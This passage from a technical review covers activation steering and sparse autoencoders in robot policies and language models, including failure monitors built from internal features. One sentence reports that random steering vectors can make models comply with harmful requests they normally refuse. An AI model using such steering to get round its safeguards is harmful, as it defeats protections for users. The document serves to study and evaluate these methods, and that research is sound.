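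$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha^{-2}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting chosen by the researchers. With $\alpha = 1$, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its size, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%.

Miao and colleagues fitted one conceptor to successful runs and another to failed runs. They combined the two into a matrix $C$ that mainly keeps directions prominent in successes but not in failures. During a new run, they mixed the filtered activations with the originals:

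$$h' = (1-\beta)h + \beta Ch.$$

The researchers fitted the method to 15 runs of each task and tested it on 30 others. In ten long simulated tasks, filtering raised π0.5's success rate from 43% to 80%, while a single steering vector raised it only to 47%. They chose an early version of the policy because the method needs failures to learn from and the fully trained version rarely failed. The gain therefore doesn't show how much steering would improve a finished robot. In simulated kitchens, where even fully trained policies often failed, success rose from 59% to 75% for GR00T N1.5 and from 32% to 46% for a policy without a language model.

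In the kitchen results, subtracting the failure directions did not help π0.5, although the researchers say it consistently helped. Filters based on successes alone reached 56%, compared with 55% for those that also used failures.

It is also unclear what the filters represent. The camera shows an object in the gripper during a successful run and on the table during a failed one, so the activations differ partly because of the outcome. Filters fitted to one task often helped with another, especially when the two tasks' failures had similar activations, which suggests that they may suppress a general cause of failure and not just supply knowledge about one task. However, the sizes of the reported gains are unreliable, because some are impossible given the success rates in the main results. One task succeeded 60% of the time without steering, so it could not have gained the reported 80 percentage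 points.

### Why the direction can depend on the state

A vector that makes a language model write French instead of English can work across many topics, because the desired change is much the same each time. The effect of a robot's movement depends more directly on the situation. For example, raising a gripper lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define linear probing and steering to take this into account. Let $x$ be the physical state, $\lambda(x)$ the policy's activations and $u$ a short sequence of movements. After those movements, the state is $F_u(x)$. Let $\psi$ be a quantity such as the height of a mug. Linear probing is possible if

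$$\psi(F_u(x)) = \lambda(x)^\top \gamma(u)$$

for every state and sequence of movements. The weights $\gamma(u)$ depend on the proposed movements, whereas an ordinary probe for the mug's current height has fixed weights.

Linear steering is possible in state $x$ if there is a vector $v(x)$ such that increasing the strength $\alpha$ never lowers the expected outcome

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \lambda(x) + \alpha v(x))}\bigl[\psi(F_u(x))\bigr].$$

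The vector may be different in every state. One of their examples, a simple vehicle, shows why. If the vehicle drives a distance $d$ without turning, its sideways position changes from $p$ to

$$p' = p + \theta d,$$

where $\theta$ is its heading. With $\theta = 0.5$, driving one metre further increases $p'$ by 0.5, but with $\theta = -0.5$ it reduces $p'$ by 0.5. A steering vector that means "drive further" therefore moves the vehicle in opposite directions in these two states.

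Jeong and colleagues first tested their theory on this vehicle, with a policy that chose among 671 sequences of movements. Steering changed the probabilities to

$$\pi_\alpha(u) \propto \pi_0(u)\, e^{\alpha \psi(F_u(x))}.$$

This always favours sequences with larger values of $\psi$. The expected outcome rises at a rate equal to the variance of $\psi$, which can't be negative. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 4 and then 8, the expected sideways position went from 0 to 0.134 and then 0.255. The experiment confirms the mathematics but provides no evidence about trained robots, because the researchers gave the policy the form their theorem requires.

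### Moving mugs with OpenVLA-OFT

The researchers then studied OpenVLA-OFT on one simulated task, placing two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 points during its runs, they tried 32 different sequences of eight movements, restoring the simulator to the same state before each one. This let them train probes to predict what each sequence would do.

A probe that predicted the white mug would stay where it was explained 64% of the variation in its height after the movements. Adding a part that depended on both the movements and the activations raised this to 95%. Probes in which a movement had the same effect in every state explained 80% to 95% of the variation in how the mugs' positions changed. Letting the effect depend on the state raised this range to 90% to 98%. The effect of a movement therefore depends on the state, but a rule that ignores this can still be fairly accurate in a single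 task.

The researchers calculated how a small change in the last layer's activations would alter the movements, and how the altered movements would affect the probe's prediction. They then shifted the activations in the direction that raised the prediction fastest, recalculating that direction for each state. The outcome rose steadily with steering strength in 138 of 140 tests, which covered seven quantities such as the height of a mug or its distance from a plate. The typical effect over the range of strengths was about 9 to 13 mm.

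Jeong and colleagues also used the weights of an ordinary probe for the current state as a fixed steering vector. When the aim was to move the white mug closer to its plate, the state-dependent vector moved it 11.9 mm closer, but the fixed one moved it 11.3 mm further away. They suggest that the policy may be compensating for the state its activations seem to represent. For instance, if the activations indicate that the mug is already near the plate, the policy may move it less far towards the plate.

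This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recalculating the direction, because the fixed vector represents where the mug is, while the state-dependent one represents how to change the movement. A fairer test would be to average the state-dependent vectors and use the result in every state. The physical tests with π0.5 suggest that a fixed direction is sometimes enough, since the probe-based controller varied only how strongly it applied that direction.

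Steering the last layer is also close to editing the robot's movements directly, because only a small output network follows that layer. In one 2.4-second run, steering towards the yellow-and-white mug brought the hand to within 24.1 cm of it, compared with 26.9 cm without steering, but the robot still headed for the white mug.

### How reliable steering is in language models

Steering with a fixed vector can be unreliable in language models too. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun and colleagues made vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven changed behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often in the opposite direction. Steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations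 for the two behaviours were easy to separate, as Hong and colleagues later found in robots.

The average of many difference vectors matches each one well only if the vectors point in similar directions. If they have equal length and a cosine similarity of $c$ with one another, each has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{c}$ with the average. This is 0.89 when $c$ is 0.8, but only 0.32 when $c$ is 0.1. The best direction can therefore depend on the input in a language model too, even though no physical state is involved.

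In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could introduce a given concept into an answer without making the answer worse. Another model rated answers from two Gemma 2 models on use of the concept, following the instruction and fluency, each from 0 to 2. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, while steering with vectors made by subtracting average activations scored 0.24.

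Steering can also damage unrelated abilities or weaken safeguards, even when it achieves its intended effect. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, found that suppressing a trait more strongly could lower a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), Korznikov and colleagues found that even steering with random vectors could make models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

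Results from 2026 are similarly uneven. Esakkiraja and colleagues' tool-calling vectors worked far better on some models and tests than on others, and Maar and colleagues had more control over rhyme sounds than over particular words.

### A changed text and a finished task

A success rate of 80% means different things for a text and a robot. For a language model, it might mean that 80% of answers mention a concept. For a robot, it might mean that 80% of runs end with every object in the right place. The tests on robots also differ in how long the steered policy had control:

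| Test | Measure of success | How long steering affected the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a physical arm, Häon and colleagues | Size of the predicted movements | Not at all |
| Mug positions, Jeong and colleagues | Change in millimetres | Eight movements |
| Approach to a mug, Jeong and colleagues | Distance from the mug | 2.4 seconds |
| Choice of object, *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* | Object that the robot handled | Until it had handled the object |
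| Long simulated tasks, Miao and colleagues | Completed task | Whole run |

Small errors matter more over a whole run. If steering causes an irreversible mistake in 2% of decisions, a robot that makes 50 decisions will complete only $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, of its runs without one. Many mistakes are reversible, however, and a robot that detects it has missed a cup can reach again. Tests on single movements can't show whether the accumulation of errors or the ability to correct them matters more. Ratings of single answers have the same limitation for language models that edit files or use websites.

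Prompting is also a much stronger baseline for language models than for robot policies. The Gemma models in *AxBench* had been trained to follow instructions, so asking for a concept was hard to beat. Robot policies often respond poorly to instructions unlike those in their demonstrations. Asking π0.5 to grasp the wine bottle at its base raised the rate of such grasps only from 28% to 40%, while the probe-based controller reached 73%. Steering can therefore look more useful in robots partly because prompting them works poorly.

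## Splitting activations into sparse features

For most steering vectors, researchers first choose a target, such as a lower lift or a particular rhyme. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they instead split a network's activations into thousands of features and then work out what each one means.

### Why one activation can have several meanings

A layer with 1,000 activations could give each of 1,000 facts its own activation. Networks seem to represent many more facts than that, which researchers call superposition. This is possible because only a few of the facts matter at any moment.

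In a small invented example, two activations represent three objects:

| Object in view | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | 0 |
| Bowl | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Plate | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first activation is −0.5 for both the bowl and the plate, so it has no single meaning. But we can recover the object by multiplying the activations by each row, adding up the products and setting negative results to zero. For the cup, the three results are 1, 0 and 0. If the cup and the bowl are both in view, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right objects at half strength. If all three objects are in view, the activations cancel out, so no method can recover the objects.

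An SAE learns directions like these rows from recorded activations $h$, without labels:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. There are usually several times as many features as activations. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

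where the first term favours an accurate reconstruction and the second favours few active features. Many newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the strongest features, for example the top 64.

### Results and doubts in language models

SAEs became popular through work on language models. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that researchers at Anthropic found features for abstract, multilingual and safety-relevant concepts in a large language model, and could change its output by editing them. A person can often name such a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Transcoders, a related kind of network, helped researchers trace how "accountant" leads to "an" in a language model.

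The main doubt about SAEs is whether they do better than simpler tools. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can train a probe on labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) notes that recent studies, including one by Kantamneni and colleagues, have questioned the quality of SAEs compared with such supervised methods.

Chanin studies how researchers choose between SAEs. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers rely on indirect scores, most of them collected in a benchmark called SAEBench. Chanin tested six of its evaluations by repeating them with different random seeds, following SAEs through training, and using artificial data with known features.

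Two of the evaluations failed. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether removing a few features damages a probe for one class without damaging probes for others. With 50 features removed, one SAE scored 0.094 on average, but a single comparison between two SAEs is reliable only if their scores differ by at least 0.083. Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether removing features makes a biased probe less biased. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse.

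The most reliable evaluation, which trains small probes on SAE features across 113 datasets, needed a difference of only 0.008. But even this evaluation did not easily separate variants of the same SAE design. Only seven of 34 measurements clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those mainly measured reconstruction. In robot policies, accurate reconstruction can guarantee very little.

### Inserting an SAE into OpenVLA

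A demanding test of an SAE is to replace a layer's activations $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and let the robot act. Jin and colleagues did this in OpenVLA, which succeeded in 68.0% of simulated runs without an SAE:

| Layer | Variance explained by the SAE | Success with the SAE inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 31 (last) | 99.5% | 34.8% |

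Grant and colleagues also found that inserting an SAE reduced OpenVLA's success to zero at every layer but the last. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, measured success rates above 95% at every layer they tested in π0.5.

A tiny error can matter so much partly because variance explained gives the most weight to the largest variations. Suppose that 99.9% of the variance in a layer reflects the scene and 0.1% reflects whether to close the gripper. An SAE could reproduce the scene perfectly, replace the gripper signal with its average and still explain 99.9% of the variance, but the robot would never close its gripper at the right time.

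Both teams also blame OpenVLA's output format. The policy writes each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins. A small error can change which bin scores highest, and each token depends on the ones before it. Choosing a neighbouring bin would change the movement by only about 1/256 of its range, so the damaging errors are probably larger jumps. Such jumps can happen because the model picks a bin as it would pick a word, and the second most likely bin may not be next to the most likely one. Jin and colleagues observed that failed runs usually collapsed to almost no movement. The camera image then stayed the same, so the policy had no new input to get it moving again.

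OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers instead. Grant and colleagues report 99.2% success with an SAE in one test, and 80.1% averaged over all layers and four groups of tasks. But this model also predicts eight movements at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuous output.

To edit a feature without adding reconstruction error, Jin and colleagues change only the part of the activation that the feature contributes:

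$$h' = h + \hat{h}(z') - \hat{h}(z),$$

where $z'$ contains the edited feature. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in $h'$ unchanged.

### Averaging over the action tokens

π0.5's action expert has 50 action tokens, one for each upcoming movement. Grant and colleagues trained some SAEs on each token separately and others on the average of all the tokens. An SAE of the second kind writes the same reconstructed vector back to every token.

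| Model | Success without SAE | SAE on each token | SAE on the average | Reconstruction error, each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 0.018 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 0.072 |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 0.008 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 0.002 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 0.010 |

Averaging ruined π0.5's performance even though the reconstruction error was at most 0.05. An SAE can reproduce an average accurately, but the average can lose differences between movements. For example, if an activation is 1 for the 25 movements that reach for a cup and −1 for the 25 that grip it, the average is 0, and even an exact reconstruction of it doesn't distinguish reaching from gripping. Reconstruction error also does not predict success across models, as the last column shows. X-VLA had a smaller error than π0.5 but lost far more of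 its success with an SAE on each token.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the architecture, and report that the choice makes no difference for SmolVLA. But because of SmolVLA's code, they had to insert its SAEs in a different place, where the SAEs changed only the output of each layer's feed-forward part and left the rest of the activation intact. With that output set to zero in one layer of the action expert, the average success rate was still about 57%. Averaging the output could hardly have done much harm, so SmolVLA's result may be due more to where the edit was made than to the model.

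The results for X-VLA and GR00T are also uncertain. Grant and colleagues state that the output of every SAE trained on averages completely replaced the original activations. But in a separate test of single settings, complete replacement gave only 3.3% success in X-VLA and 2.0% in GR00T, far below the averages in the table. Adding only the SAE's edit to the original activations gave 100% and 82.0%. The same change raised OpenVLA-OFT from zero to 73.3%. Grant and colleagues did not try this method with an averaged SAE in π0.5, so that model's collapse to 3.3% applies only to complete replacement.

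A technique developed for language did not transfer well either. It trains an SAE to give neighbouring tokens similar features, which makes sense for text because a topic usually continues from word to word. Grant and colleagues applied it to successive moments of a robot's run, and all five models succeeded less often than with an ordinary SAE on each token. In most models, the features at neighbouring moments became nearly identical, but a robot needs small differences between moments to close its gripper at the right time. The researchers tried only the default strength of this training objective, and a weaker setting might do less harm.

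### Features that change when the movement changes

A robot policy's features are harder to name than a language model's because its output is movement. Jin and colleagues therefore looked for features that change at important moments in a run. Their method works in four steps:

1. A program finds the fewest points that describe the path of the robot's hand closely when joined by straight lines. There are about four to seven per run.
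2. It groups similar points from different runs of the same task, using the camera images, the state of the robot and the time. These groups are the events, such as a grasp or a release.
3. It ranks each feature by how well its activation around these events matches a brief pulse, a step up or a step down.
4. The researchers set the top-ranked features to zero, one at a time, and run the policy again.

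In OpenVLA's last layer, this reduced average success from 68.0% to 48.8%. Removing the features that were most active around the events, or most active overall, reduced it only to about 64%. Removing random features did not reduce it. Timing therefore helped identify features that matter in OpenVLA.

In π0.5's action expert, timing made little difference. Removing a single top-ranked feature usually reduced success to almost zero under all three rankings. Removing random features did much less damage, but this control is not entirely fair, because removing a feature subtracts $z_i d_i$, which is a larger change when the feature is strongly active.

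The researchers addressed this with a milder test, in which every edit changed the activations by the same amount. They reduced the chosen SAE feature to 60% of its normal strength and matched the size of the other edits:

| Direction edited | π0.5 success |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| SAE feature | 77.0% |
| Principal component | 79.5% |
| Single activation | 83.0% |
| Random direction | 89.0% |

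The SAE feature had the largest effect, but its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the principal component, which a much older method can find. None of these edits clearly affected OpenVLA, so the test can't show whether SAE features are better than other directions in that model.

The features are probably not specific to the events that led to their selection. When Jin and colleagues suppressed a feature chosen for one task, success fell by about as much on a different task. The features may take part in general functions such as reaching and gripping. Some features change how a movement looks without making it fail. Amplifying one randomly sampled feature by half made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average.

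### Features that warn of a failure

SAE features can also be used to monitor a robot without disturbing it, because monitoring only reads the activations. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) trained a simple classifier in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* to predict whether OpenVLA would complete a long task, using SAE features averaged over the last 40 steps. They compared it with the same classifier trained on the original activations.

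They also checked whether the warning came in time. For each failed run, they reset the simulator to saved moments and let the policy try again from there. The point of no return is the moment after which at most about 10% of these attempts succeed.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a similar monitor but restricted it to features they could name. A name such as "bowl grasped" had to be true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, including in runs that had played no part in choosing the name. Both studies measured AUROC, the probability that a failing case gets a higher risk score than a successful one:

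| Test | SAE features | Original activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, long tasks (Rogers and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Same tasks, before the point of no return | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, Object suite (Ahmed and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal suite (Ahmed and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, simulation (Ahmed and colleagues) | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, pot and lid on a physical stove (Ahmed and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.74 |

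The SAE features do about as well as the original activations. The largest gap is 0.71 against 0.65, and the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it can make their information easier for a simple classifier to use but cannot add any. In π0.5, however, Ahmed and colleagues' monitor produced false alarms in 3% of successful runs instead of 6%.

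Early warnings are less reliable than these scores might suggest. At a low threshold, Rogers and colleagues' monitor flagged 88% of failures before the point of no return, but it also raised an alarm in 64% of successful runs. At a high threshold, false alarms fell to 14% of successful runs, but timely warnings fell to 33% of failures. The monitor may also predict failure partly by recognising the task, since OpenVLA completed one task 80% of the time and another only 12%. A baseline given only the task and the time would show how much the activations add.

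The main advantage of features is that they might explain why an alarm went off. Rogers and colleagues found a feature that was strongest in runs where the arm had stalled beside a coffee pot, and 29 of the 30 runs where it was strongest failed. Ahmed and colleagues give an example in which the feature for closing the gripper becomes active while the feature for being near the bowl stays off. This suggests that the model decided to close the gripper too early, which an observer could not distinguish from misjudging its position.

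A language model turned their feature record into a short diagnosis. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of its answers about details such as the grasp matched the record, but it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well. The researchers attribute the wrong diagnoses to the list of concepts, which covers too few stages of a task to distinguish the failures.

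### When single activations are enough

Small convolutional agents can often be interpreted without an SAE. Mini and colleagues found the maze network's cheese channels by looking at them, and 59 of the 96 channels in a Sokoban network are readable path channels. These networks have few kinds of object to represent. Each channel also has a separate value for each place on the grid, so the network doesn't have to combine "cheese" and "top left" in one number. Both facts reduce but don't remove the need for superposition, since even the cheese channels do more than locate the cheese.

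Ahmed and colleagues tested single activations directly in robot policies. In OpenVLA, no single activation or neuron passed their naming rule, while SAE features did. In the action experts of π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, some single activations also passed, mostly for the direction of the next movement. SAEs had the greatest advantage for facts about the robot's state. Activations close to the output may already line up with the actions, so size is not the only factor.

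How researchers train and label an SAE also affects what they find. Swann and colleagues, who steered π0.5 with SAE features, classed at most one feature in ten as general. The rest were active in only a few episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging activations over all tokens before training, and found many more features that were general with SAEs trained on individual token activations.

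An SAE is most useful when researchers can't list in advance what a network might represent. If they can, single activations and ordinary probes require fewer resources and should at least serve as baselines.

### Prediction errors in Llama

SAEs have also revealed something in a language model that resembles a part of reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they calculate a prediction error:

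$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a).$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. Suppose an agent expects 3 points from going left. It goes left, receives no reward, and reaches a state where it expects 5 points. With $\gamma = 1$, the error is 0 + 5 − 3 = 2, so going left was better than expected.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B a text game in which it chose left or right twice and received points only after the second choice. The model often learned the best choices over 30 rounds, although its weights never changed. A method that counts future rewards described its choices better than one that counts only immediate rewards.

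The researchers then trained SAEs on every layer and compared each feature with the prediction errors of a simulated learner. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the errors. Its activation rose or fell when rewards or the effects of actions changed unexpectedly. Switching it off made Llama play worse and less like the simulated learner, while switching off the feature with the weakest correlation did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's.

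Llama also had to predict the moves of a learning agent in a 5×5 grid. It did worse when the researchers randomised the rewards in the text, so it was not just copying earlier moves. Switching off four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made its predictions worse, while switching off control features had very little effect.

These controls have the same weakness as the random features in π0.5, because a feature unrelated to prediction errors may be almost inactive during the game. Demircan and colleagues knew the prediction errors in advance, so they could have trained a probe instead, but the SAE gave them a single feature to switch off.

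In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program outside the network uses the prediction error to update the weights. Llama's weights stay fixed, so its prediction error can affect later choices only through activations. The maze network has no memory, so it would have no obvious use for a prediction error while it plays. The recurrent agents in ForageWorld would be a better place to look for one, because they learn where food is during each run.
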